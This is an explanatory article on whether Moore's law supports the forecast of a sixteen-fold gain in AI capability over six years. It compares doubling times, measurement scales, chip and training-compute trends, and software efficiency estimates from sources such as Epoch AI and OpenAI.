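# Moore's law applied to AI capability: the forecast of a sixteen-fold gain in six years

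## Why eighteen-month doubling gives a sixteen-fold gain in six years

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components manufacturers fit on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. The engineer Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, first described the trend in 1965. People now commonly use the term to mean that computing power doubles every eighteen months. Some writers apply this rule to artificial intelligence (AI), reasoning that AI runs on computers and should improve as they do. If the capability of AI systems doubled every eighteen months, it would be sixteen times greater after six years.

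The forecast of a sixteen-fold gain has no single author. It follows from the eighteen-month figure because six years contain four eighteen-month periods, and doubling four times gives a factor of sixteen. Whether the forecast describes AI depends on what people mean by capability and how they measure it.

### The arithmetic

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double while growing at a constant percentage rate. Six years is 72 months, or four periods of eighteen months, so a quantity that doubles every eighteen months grows by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. More generally, a quantity with a doubling time of D months grows over T months by a factor of 2 raised to the power T/D. A doubling time of eighteen months means growing about 59% a year.

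| Doubling time | Doublings in six years | Gain after six years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3 | 8-fold |
| 18 months | 4 | 16-fold |
| 12 months | 6 | 64-fold |
| 7 months | about 10.3 | about 1,250-fold |
| 4 months | 18 | about 262,000-fold |

The doubling time is in the exponent, so a modest change in it greatly changes the six-year gain. Twenty months instead of eighteen gives a twelve-fold gain, and sixteen months gives nearly twenty-three-fold. Writers differ even on the doubling time for chips. The computer scientist Jim Gray used eighteen months in *What Next?*, his 1999 list of research goals for computing, while TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI is progressing faster than Moore's law* gives two years, which would cut the six-year gain to eight-fold. The two shortest doubling times in the table come from measurements of how long a software task AI systems can finish.

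### Applying Moore's law to intelligence

Marcus Hutter, a theorist of AI, used the eighteen-month figure in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He cited an estimate that world economic output doubles every fifteen years, and suggested that if computers came to dominate the economy, it might grow as fast as computing speed. Output would then double every eighteen months and grow sixteen-fold in six years, rather than by about a third.

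Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made a looser claim on Twitter on 26 February 2023, suggesting that Moore's law might soon have a successor under which "the amount of intelligence in the universe doubles every 18 months". The AI Plug newsletter's *#5 Elon battles "Woke AI"* reproduced the post and reported that many people rolled their eyes at it, but suggested the idea might not be so controversial, depending on how intelligence is defined.

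LDCloud's *The father of ChatGPT proposed a new Moore's Law* (2023) collected some of the replies. The computer scientist Grady Booch asked what on earth Altman was talking about. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, replied that it was hype about AI that was doubling every eighteen months. An AI scientist at Meta complained that Altman hadn't defined "intelligence".

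That last complaint is the serious one. Altman wrote about the amount of intelligence, which could double if data centres ran twice as many copies of the same model, even if no model became cleverer. LDCloud suggested several possible measures, including computing power and academic publications, but these grow at very different speeds. The yearly number of AI papers took roughly a decade to double after 2010, and at that pace it would grow by about 50% in six years, far less than sixteen-fold.

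Altman made the comparison again in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about ten-fold a year, and called this "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law. Price is much easier to measure than intelligence, but a lower price for a given level of AI does not raise that level.

### The four assumptions

Getting from Moore's law to a sixteen-fold gain in AI capability takes four assumptions.

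1. Capability has a scale on which "twice as much" has meaning. This is false if the available scores show only which system is ahead, or by how many points.
2. Capability doubles at a constant rate. This is false if the doubling time lengthens or shortens during the six years.
3. That rate is the hardware rate. This is false if a doubling of computing power brings more or less than a doubling of capability, or if capability grows for other reasons.
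4. The gain carries over to useful work. This is false if a system that scores sixteen times higher gets far less than sixteen times as much done.

Capability has no scale, so writers often substitute something they can count. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said in 2024 that the capabilities of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Over six years, that range gives a gain of between 35-fold and more than 21,000-fold. Marcus, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, pointed out that the study behind the claim had instead measured how much compute (the number of arithmetic operations) a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Marcus is right, because a model that matches last year's standard with half the compute is more efficient but may be no more capable. IEEE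 Spectrum's *Large Language Models Are Improving Exponentially* made a similar substitution. It reported a doubling of "capabilities", but METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, had found that the length of the software tasks AI systems could complete doubled every seven months.

A well-known objection is that the doubling rate may not stay constant. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), calls the assumption that it will the "trillion pound baby fallacy": a baby may double its weight in its first four months, but nobody expects the doubling to continue until college. At that pace, a newborn of 3.5 kilograms would weigh more than 900 tonnes on its sixth birthday.

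Nobody knows even roughly where AI's growth will stop, as we do with a baby's, and the early data give little help. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a critique of Mollick's claim, depends on the difference between exponential growth and logistic growth, which follows almost the same path at first but then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 20. After eighteen months, a logistic curve might be at 1.9 and an exponential one at 2, a gap that test noise could easily hide. After six years, the logistic curve would be at about 9 and the exponential at 16. After twelve years, the logistic curve would still be under 19, while the exponential would be at 256.

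Unlike the baby, computing kept doubling for a very long time. Gray made Marcus's point with bacteria, which double every twenty minutes until something limits them, but noted that the information industry had sustained its growth for a century by inventing a way around each barrier. The pace still changed. According to *What Next?*, the computing performance that a given sum could buy doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that.

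A doubling time can also shrink. Hutter quotes an argument in which AI systems of human ability take over speeding up computers. Each doubling of speed takes two years of work, but the systems run on the computers they are improving, so they work faster after each doubling. The first doubling would take two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months, for a total of three years and nine months. Hutter also discusses obstacles, including diminishing returns, where each improvement is harder to find than the last, and deliberate prevention.

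Altman himself gives a reason to doubt that capability grows at the same rate as hardware. The first of his three observations is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each doubling of resources would therefore add the same amount to intelligence, and a sixteen-fold increase would add four times that amount, however intelligent the model was to begin with. A company's computing power may also grow faster than Moore's law predicts, because the company can buy more chips as well as better ones.

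How much four doublings would help a user depends on the task. One contributor to *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, expects the chance of success at a task to follow an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of compute rises. In the simplest version of such a curve, the odds of success grow in proportion to compute. Sixteen times the compute would then raise a success rate of 50% to 94%, which most users would notice at once. The same increase would raise a rate of 94% to 99.6%, and a rate of 0.1% to only about 1.6%.

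How much useful work a gain in capability produces is just as uncertain, and the sources disagree about it. Gray remarked that only the underlying technology doubled every eighteen months, while the computer science literature grew by about 15% a year, doubling every five years. Over six years, computing power would therefore grow sixteen-fold and the literature about 2.3-fold. Papers are a crude measure of research, but the gap is large. Altman expects the reverse for AI. He thinks that as intelligence rises in equal steps, its social and economic value grows faster than exponentially, though he gives no measurement to support this. If he is right, the sixteen-fold forecast could be too low for economic value even if it is too high for intelligence.

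### Ratio scales and interval scales

"Sixteen times as much" has meaning only on a ratio scale, which is a scale with a true zero, such as length. A 32-metre wall is sixteen times as long as a 2-metre plank, and the ratio is the same in feet, because zero metres and zero feet both mean no length.

Temperature in degrees Celsius is different, because the ratio between two temperatures depends on where the scale puts zero. Somebody chose that point for both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The Celsius reading on a 32 °C afternoon is sixteen times the reading on a 2 °C morning, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 89.6 and 35.6 degrees, a ratio of about 2.5. Differences can still be compared, since a rise of 30 Celsius degrees is three times a rise of 10 in either unit. A scale on which differences have meaning but ratios do not is called an interval scale.

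Many measures of intelligence have the same limitation. Test designers set the average IQ at 100 and, on most tests, the standard deviation at 15. Sixteen times the average would be an IQ of 1,600, a hundred standard deviations above the mean. No test could measure such a score or make it meaningful. The post that opened the LessWrong discussion describes figures like "IQ 3000", which had circulated on the forum, as highly implausible and perhaps physically impossible.

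Altman's logarithm also fails as a ratio scale, because the percentage gain depends on the unit used to count operations. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the base-ten logarithm is 24, and sixteen times the compute raises it to 25.2, a gain of 5%. If the operations are counted in trillions, the logarithms are 12 and 13.2, a gain of 10%. The difference is 1.2 in both cases. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, a forecaster can say how many points it will rise in six years but not how many times greater it will be.

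Percentage scores on a test have a zero, but they also have a maximum. A reader commenting on Marcus's 2024 post observed that a model with 85% accuracy cannot double it. Its errors can still fall sixteen-fold, from 15% to just under 1%. The new model would then be sixteen times as good measured by mistakes, but only 1.17 times as good measured by correct answers.

### More, faster, cheaper, fewer errors, longer tasks

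People may interpret the claim that AI will be "sixteen times better" differently. If a system now writes a market report in eight hours, for $160, with sixteen factual errors, the improvement could be in speed, cost or accuracy.

- More: sixteen copies of the system write sixteen reports in the same eight hours.
- Faster: the report is ready in half an hour.
- Cheaper: the report costs $10.
- Fewer errors: the report contains one error.
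- Longer tasks: the system can take on a project that would occupy a skilled person for sixteen days, where before it could manage only one day's work.

All five quantities are on ratio scales, so "sixteen times" can describe each of them, but a gain in one does not convert into a gain in another. Sixteen copies of the system produce sixteen reports with sixteen errors each, and together they cost $2,560 at the old price. A system that is only faster or cheaper makes the same mistakes sooner or for less money. For someone who has to check every report by hand, fewer errors might be worth more than all the other gains combined, while a firm that needs rough first drafts of ten thousand reports would care mostly about price.

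Forecasters tend to mean one of these without saying which. The argument that Hutter quotes is about speed. In *Three Observations*, Altman asks readers to imagine a software agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps) with the skill of a fairly junior engineer, and then a thousand or a million of them, which is a gain in number. He says each would still need a lot of supervision and would lack the biggest new ideas. Multiplying the agents by sixteen would also multiply the supervision they need, unless they became more reliable.

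Longer tasks and fewer errors are the easiest pair to confuse, because both suggest competence. METR's best-known figures give the length of task that a system completes half the time. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate does not account for reliability, and that the tasks all come from software development. A system could go from one-hour tasks to sixteen-hour tasks on that measure and still fail at half of them. If its user had to redo the work by hand, each failure would then take two working days to fix instead of an hour.

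## Computer chips: what Moore's law measured and how fast AI hardware grows

The sixteen-fold forecast is based on the growth rate of computer hardware, but different measures of hardware grow at very different rates. The number of transistors on a chip usually grows about eight-fold in six years. The compute that companies use to train their largest AI models has been growing several thousand-fold in the same time. Both quantities are on ratio scales, so "sixteen times as much" has a clear meaning for each.

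### What Moore plotted in 1965

A chip, or integrated circuit, is an electronic circuit printed onto a thin wafer of silicon. Its components include resistors and transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote an article for the trade magazine *Electronics* about how many components a chip could hold. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The End of Moore’s Law* that the article's famous graph has only four real data points: 8 components in 1962, 16 in 1963, 32 in 1964 and 64 in 1965. A fifth point, for 1959, represents a single component rather than a chip. Moore extended the line by ten years, with the number doubling each year, to about 65,000 components in 1975.

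Moore plotted the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component, according to the Computer History Museum's *Moore’s Law@50*. Printing a chip takes about the same time however many components it has, so adding more makes each one cheaper, until the circuit is so intricate that small flaws ruin too many chips.

The forecast held for the ten years it covered. In 1975 Moore looked at newer data and predicted that the pace would slow by the end of the decade to "a doubling every two years, rather than every year", as The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* recounts. At the slower rate, the expected gain over six years was eight-fold instead of 64-fold.

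Moore attributed the eighteen-month figure to his Intel colleague Dave House, who was talking about the performance of computers, not the number of components. House expected chips to get faster because they would have more transistors and each transistor would switch faster. If the number of transistors doubles every two years, it grows 1.68-fold in eighteen months, so faster switching has to add another 19% for performance to double.

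### Why transistors stopped getting faster and cheaper

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his team at IBM described how engineers could make transistors smaller and faster without overheating the chip. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30% and lower its voltage by the same proportion, its area halves, because 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, and twice as many fit in the same space. Each transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast using half the power, so the chip does far more work without giving off more heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and it helped them raise clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, from about 5 million in 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000.

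Dennard scaling stopped working in the early 2000s. In very small transistors, current leaks through even when the switch is off, and lowering the voltage further makes the leak worse, so chips began to run hotter than Dennard's rules predicted. Clock speeds levelled off at around 3.5 billion steps a second, a plateau the magazine Asterisk dates to 2004. House's eighteen-month doubling time had depended on rising switching speeds.

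Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. This helps only if the cores can share the work. The computer designer Gene Amdahl had worked out the limit in 1967: if a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, sixteen cores make it only 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. This limits neural network training much less, because most of the work is multiplication and addition that a chip can do side by side. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first designed for drawing video game images, are very good at it. Brooks called this a lucky break for GPU makers. He also objected to people who cite GPUs as proof that Moore's law still holds, because they have replaced Moore's count of components with a count of calculations per dollar.

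The price of a transistor stopped following the old trend a few years after clock speed did. According to estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reproduced in Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and later rose to levels last seen around 2005. If this one firm's estimates are right, Moore's law in its original sense, which described the number of components per chip at the lowest cost per component, ended more than a decade ago, even though the number on the best chips kept doubling about every two years.

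### Transistors, price-performance and training compute

People who compare AI with Moore's law may have any of three quantities in mind.

Transistors per chip is the measure closest to what Moore counted. In early 2017, Brooks put its doubling time at slightly more than two years, so its gain over six years may be a little under eight-fold.

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimated it by dividing the combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. Epoch AI found that price-performance rose by 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, it would grow about 11-fold in six years. The statistical uncertainty runs from 36% to 66% a year, or from six-fold to 21-fold over six years, so a sixteen-fold gain is possible.

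Three years is a short record, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison gives much the same average. Nvidia's GB300, which buyers began receiving in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, a gain of 49% a year over nine years. According to Epoch AI, older data on GPUs of all kinds showed price-performance doubling every 2.46 years, a rate that would give only a 5.4-fold gain in six years. All these figures use the top speed on a chip's specification sheet, and real programs run slower.

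Computing kept getting cheaper after transistors stopped getting cheaper, partly because designers learned to get more arithmetic out of each transistor. Asterisk gives the example of Google's third-generation TPU, a chip for neural networks only. It was two to four times as fast as a widely used Nvidia GPU, even though Google's manufacturer used an older process with larger transistors.

Training compute, the computation used to train one model, has grown about five-fold a year for the largest language models since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The plausible range is four-fold to six-fold a year. At four-fold, training compute doubles every six months, and twelve doublings in six years give a 4,096-fold gain. Companies have released few details of their largest models since early 2025, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

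| Quantity | Growth a year | Gain in six years | Time to grow sixteen-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.4-fold | 8-fold | 8 years |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.5-fold | about 11-fold | about 7 years |
| Training compute, low estimate | 4-fold | 4,096-fold | 2 years |
| Training compute, central estimate | 5-fold | about 15,600-fold | 21 months |

The eighteen-month rule therefore slightly overstates how fast chips improve and greatly understates how fast training compute grows. Anyone forecasting AI from "the hardware rate" must first choose one of these rows, and the choice changes the forecast by a factor of more than a thousand.

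### Where the growth in training compute comes from

A training run can use more compute by using faster chips, using more chips, or running for longer. Epoch AI estimated that, in the models that used the most compute, chip speed had grown 1.41-fold a year since 2018, the number of chips 1.69-fold, and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.6-fold a year. A direct estimate of total compute gives 4.2-fold. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, because developers do not publish all three numbers for every model.

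Over six years, those rates would make chips about eight times as fast, clusters 23 times as large and training runs 13 times as long. Most people mean the gain in chip speed when they talk about Moore's law, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the doublings across all three.

More chips and longer runs cost more money, and *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows five-fold while its cost grows 3.5-fold, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, close to the measured growth in price-performance. On these figures, higher spending accounts for more than three-quarters of the doublings in compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned, used a lower figure for cost growth, 2.5-fold a year, but spending would still account for more than half of the doublings at that rate.

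Chip sales show a similar split. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose sixteen-fold in constant dollars, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold over the same period.

Spending cannot sustain this growth the way transistor counts sustained theirs. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $184 billion in six years.

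### "AI and Compute" and its 3.5-month doubling

Much of the talk about AI outrunning Moore's law goes back to *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by OpenAI. It estimated the compute used to train about fifteen well-known AI systems. Where possible, the researchers counted the additions and multiplications in training. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and assumed that the chips were doing useful work about a third of the time. For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that trained on two GPUs for less than a week, the two methods agreed to within about 7%.

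OpenAI's original text, which the research group AI Impacts quoted, gave a doubling time for compute of 3.5 months since 2012. The version now on OpenAI's site gives 3.4 months. Compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, whereas doubling every eighteen months would have produced only a 12-fold increase. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

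Sceptics argued that if growing budgets were driving the trend, the largest projects would soon cost more than even Google or Amazon could afford. One estimate at the time was that the trend could last about two and a half more years.

Later data made the growth look slower. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) covered more than 120 systems and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. OpenAI had fitted its line to only fifteen systems, so a few very large projects near the end heavily influenced it. Over six years, OpenAI's doubling time of 3.5 months gives a gain of about 1.6 million-fold, compared with 4,096-fold for a doubling time of six months.

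A further update from Epoch AI found signs that growth among the very largest models slowed around 2018, to about four-fold a year. The sceptics were right that the 3.5-month pace would not last, but companies kept raising their budgets, and growth settled at a rate still far above Moore's law.

The 2022 analysis also found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, so the popular eighteen-month rule was a fair guide to its growth for most of the history of AI. The forecast of a sixteen-fold gain would have been roughly right for compute in 1990, but it was badly out of date by 2015.

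### Why the doubling was never automatic

Each doubling under Moore's law took more work than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each one achieves. They estimate that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept growing exponentially only because research effort also grew greatly.

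The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported the same finding, that research productivity in semiconductors was falling by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort roughly every ten years to keep the same pace. Keeping Moore's law going for six more years would take about 50% more researchers.

The industry also organised itself around the forecast. Brooks describes how makers of memory chips knew from Moore's law when customers would expect the next size, and planned their factories to have it ready. Computer designers could choose parts two years ahead because they knew what would be on sale. This planning helped make the forecast come true, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Carmakers would also profit from doubling fuel economy every two years, but no amount of planning would let them. Chips were unusual because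 a switch only has to be clearly on or off, and a smaller switch works just as well for that.

Better chips are also of little use if the rest of the computer is too slow. A processor often has to wait for data from memory, and memory has improved much more slowly. Asterisk reports that over twenty years the arithmetic speed of chips rose 90,000-fold, while the data rate of standard memory rose only 30-fold. The article, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, estimated that this bottleneck might limit growth in training compute to three-fold by 2030 unless engineers found ways around it. Engineers evidently found some, since training compute growing five-fold a year passes that limit in about eight months. The article had suggested several, including stacked memory, which is faster but far more expensive, and algorithms that fetch data less often.

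Finally, each generation of chips needs a larger market than the one before, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law. Personal computers and then smartphones provided that market for decades. When one product or technology neared its limit, companies moved to another, and so got around the barriers that Gray described. Orders from AI companies now help pay for new chips, so the pace of hardware improvement is partly a result of enthusiasm for AI as well as a cause of it.

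### What could limit growth to 2030

*AI in 2030* forecasts that training compute will keep growing four- to five-fold a year until the end of the decade. The largest models of 2030 would then use about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, whereas doubling every eighteen months would give ten times as much over the same period. The paper identifies no single obstacle that would clearly stop this growth. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or electricity as the most likely causes of a slowdown.

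Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but they will probably contribute less in future. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. If the trend since 2020 continues, the largest models will reach that limit around 2027. Even if runs stopped getting longer, faster chips and more chips would still increase training compute about 180-fold in six years at the measured rates.

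Electricity is a harder constraint. The largest training runs of 2025 drew more than 100 megawatts, and *AI in 2030* projects that the largest will draw about 10 gigawatts by 2030, which only the largest power stations can produce. Developers could spread a run over several sites or build their own solar and gas plants, but according to the same forecast, supplying more than a few gigawatts may prove unmanageable by then. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have to commit to much of their 2028 capacity now.

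Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about four-fold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's total stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the industry because they started with a small share, probably 15–20% between them at the end of 2025. If they began with 20% and kept growing four-fold a year while the world's stock tripled each year, they would hold about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the industry could make chips, though money may run short before that.

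To keep up four-fold growth at that point, the world would have to more than double its investment in AI chips and data centres every year. That investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of world output. Three more doublings would take it to $8 trillion. Epoch AI thinks investment could grow that much only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about six-fold in 2023, but growth has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

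*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the yearly growth of "effective compute" by multiplying 1.5-fold growth in computing per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in investment and three-fold growth in software efficiency. The paper rounds the result down to ten-fold a year, which would mean a ten-billion-fold increase over a decade. Investment alone would grow about 9,500-fold in that time and, starting from $1 trillion a year, would reach dozens of times the present output of the world economy. To allow for doubts about investment, the paper also gives an estimate without it, in which the cost of running a fixed AI workload still falls at least four-fold a year, mostly through better software.

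Total computing power would keep growing even if companies spent the same amount on chips every year, because they would still be adding to their stock and the chips would still be improving. If price-performance kept improving at its recent rate, the same yearly budget would buy about 11 times as much computing power after six years.

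## Software efficiency and price: the same result for less

A better program can produce the same result with less computing. If programs improve at a steady percentage rate, their gains multiply those of the hardware. For example, software that needs a quarter of the computing, run on chips four times as fast, finishes a job in a sixteenth of the time. Researchers have measured such gains in AI, and several of their estimates exceed the rate of Moore's law. These measurements hold the result fixed, so they show only how much less computing it takes.

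### The old dispute over software

In the 1980s, many managers hoped for an invention that would make software cheaper as quickly as hardware was getting cheaper. In *No Silver Bullet*, the software engineer Fred Brooks (1987) told them not to expect "twofold gains every two years". He thought hardware was the exception. The performance computers offered for the money had grown a millionfold in thirty years, or doubled every eighteen months, and he knew of no other technology that had improved as fast.

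Fred Brooks's "No Silver Bullet" divides a programmer's work into two parts. The essential part is deciding exactly what the program should do and testing that design. The accidental part is putting the design into a form that a machine can run. Better tools shrink only the accidental part. Programming languages closer to human ones had raised productivity about five-fold, but the work they had eliminated could not yield further gains. A tool that eliminated all the accidental work would make programmers ten times as productive only if that work took up nine-tenths of their time. For a sixteen-fold gain, it would have to take up about 94%.

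In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in 2000, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, complained of a "reverse Moore's Law", under which programs grew slower and more bloated as chips improved. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster but had to run overnight to do the same job.

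Lanier gave several reasons. Doubling the amount of data often more than doubles the work, and disks had grown faster than the connections computers used to read them. He also blamed what he called brittleness, meaning that software breaks when its parts don't match exactly, so programmers spend much of their effort making new code work with old. His example doesn't show that indexing programs had become less efficient, though, because the two machines didn't index the same files, and the new laptop had far more to index.

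In October 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves questioned software progress in AI in response to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who predicted that superhuman AI would transform the world by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that writing the software would take a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch.

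They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. In the passage that knoxa quotes in *Existential risk from AI*, they observe that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Language models have since weakened this argument, because engineers trained them without first working out how people think.

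Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, said critics had been making the complaint about software since his 1999 book. His best evidence that software also improves exponentially was a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, which described an enormous speed-up in linear programming.

### Linear programming: from 82 years to one minute

Linear programming is a method for finding the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule for a factory, when every cost and limit is a simple sum. The mathematician Martin Grötschel looked at one such problem, which would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. *Algorithms outpace Moore's law for AI* (2018) repeats his explanation that hardware had become 1,000 times as fast and algorithms 43,000 times as fast.

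The figures are consistent, since 82 years is about 43 million minutes, and the 1,000-fold gain from hardware multiplied by the 43,000-fold gain from algorithms is 43 million. A thousand-fold gain in fifteen years is ten doublings, one every eighteen months, which matches the popular version of Moore's law. The algorithms doubled in speed about every twelve months, which gives a 71-fold gain in six years.

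The same article reports a longer record of gains in mixed integer programming, from work by Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT. In these problems, some of the answers have to be whole numbers, such as how many warehouses to build. Between 1991 and 2013, better algorithms made solving them 580,000 times as fast, while the fastest supercomputers became 320,000 times as fast. Both speeds doubled roughly every 14 months.

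Kurzweil's example, a 43,000-fold improvement, was unusually large. Sorting a list is at least as common a task, but sorting algorithms have improved far less since the early 1960s, because programmers already had methods close to the theoretical minimum number of comparisons. How fast an algorithm improves depends on how inefficient the first versions were, and nobody knows that in advance.

The linear-programming figures are also a better response to Lanier than to Allen. They show that software can get faster at a steady rate for many years. But the 1988 program would have found the same production plan if left running for 82 years, whereas Allen wanted to know when software would do something that no existing program could do at all.

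### AlexNet: 44 times less compute in seven years

To measure software efficiency in AI, researchers fix a level of performance and measure how much compute different methods need to reach it. In 2020 OpenAI did this using the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its researchers trained newer networks, mostly from publicly available code, and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

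By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to train to the same performance. The requirement had halved about every 16 months. That rate gives a 23-fold gain over six years, so the eighteen-month rule's forecast of sixteen-fold would have been decent. OpenAI pointed out that the gain multiplies with cheaper hardware. It calculated that computing had become 11 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, assuming a two-year doubling time for Moore's law. Together, the two would make it nearly 500 times cheaper to train such a network.

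Efficiency improved faster on other tasks, but over shorter periods. The transformer, a new design, beat a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. The board-game program AlphaZero matched its predecessor from one year earlier with eight times less compute. OpenAI retrained its program for the video game Dota 2 and, three months after the original, beat it with five times less compute. At that last rate, the gain over six years would have been about 60 quadrillion-fold.

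These bursts probably happen because the first system to do something new usually wastes compute. OpenAI compared AI research to a two-stroke cycle in which researchers first use a lot of compute to get a new ability and then refine it until it needs much less. Its measurements cover only the second stroke. They exclude the gain from AlexNet itself, which may have made a task feasible that previously required far too much compute, so they can understate progress as well as overstate it. They also cover only the final training run, not the failed experiments before it.

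### Language models: scale, data and disputed rates

Estimates for language models are higher and much less certain. A newsletter post from Epoch AI collected estimates of how much the compute needed for a fixed ability falls each year, which ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The post's own best guess is ten-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two-fold and 50-fold. Over six years, even the bottom of that range gives a 64-fold gain, and the best guess gives a million-fold gain.

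Researchers get these figures in two ways, and neither is reliable. Some choose a test score, find the models that have reached it, and plot the least compute anyone needed against the date. Often only a handful of models qualify, and a few of the resulting trend lines imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Others fit a formula to many models at once. MIT CSAIL described one such study, by researchers at Epoch, MIT and Northeastern University, as the most extensive so far. It estimated that the compute needed falls about 2.8-fold a year, halving every eight months.

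The estimated growth rate depends on the formula's assumptions. In one of the studies that Epoch AI discusses, the researchers assumed that every company had equally good software at any given date. But some companies have better methods and data than others, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of the original figure. Developers also train their models to do well on popular tests, which makes the software look more efficient than it is at ordinary work.

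A ten-fold efficiency gain every year is hard to reconcile with the changes in the models' designs. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at that rate it should use compute nearly a million times as efficiently, but the two have broadly similar designs. Epoch AI considers two explanations.

The first is better data. Early developers trained their models on raw web pages. Developers now filter the pages, pay experts to write material, and generate text with other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

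The second explanation is that some improvements raise efficiency more when a developer trains with more compute. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design it replaced when both trained with 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations, roughly the scale of the large training runs the study considered, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so this estimate assumes the trend holds for another five powers of ten.

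The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If better data is the main cause, developers could keep improving their software even if their computing budgets stopped growing. If scale is the main cause, much of the measured improvement came from a few old inventions that companies exploited by buying more chips, and progress would slow when chip purchases slowed. Multiplying a software rate by a hardware rate, as OpenAI did for AlexNet, would then be risky, because the software rate partly depends on the hardware rate.

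GPT-2 is a useful check because people have repeatedly trained models that match it. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that training the largest version cost $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it for $672, a 74-fold fall from the higher figure in five years. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about ten, better data and less repetition in training for a factor of three, and fuller use of the chips for the remaining factor of about 2.25. Some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so fuller use of the chips might have contributed almost nothing.

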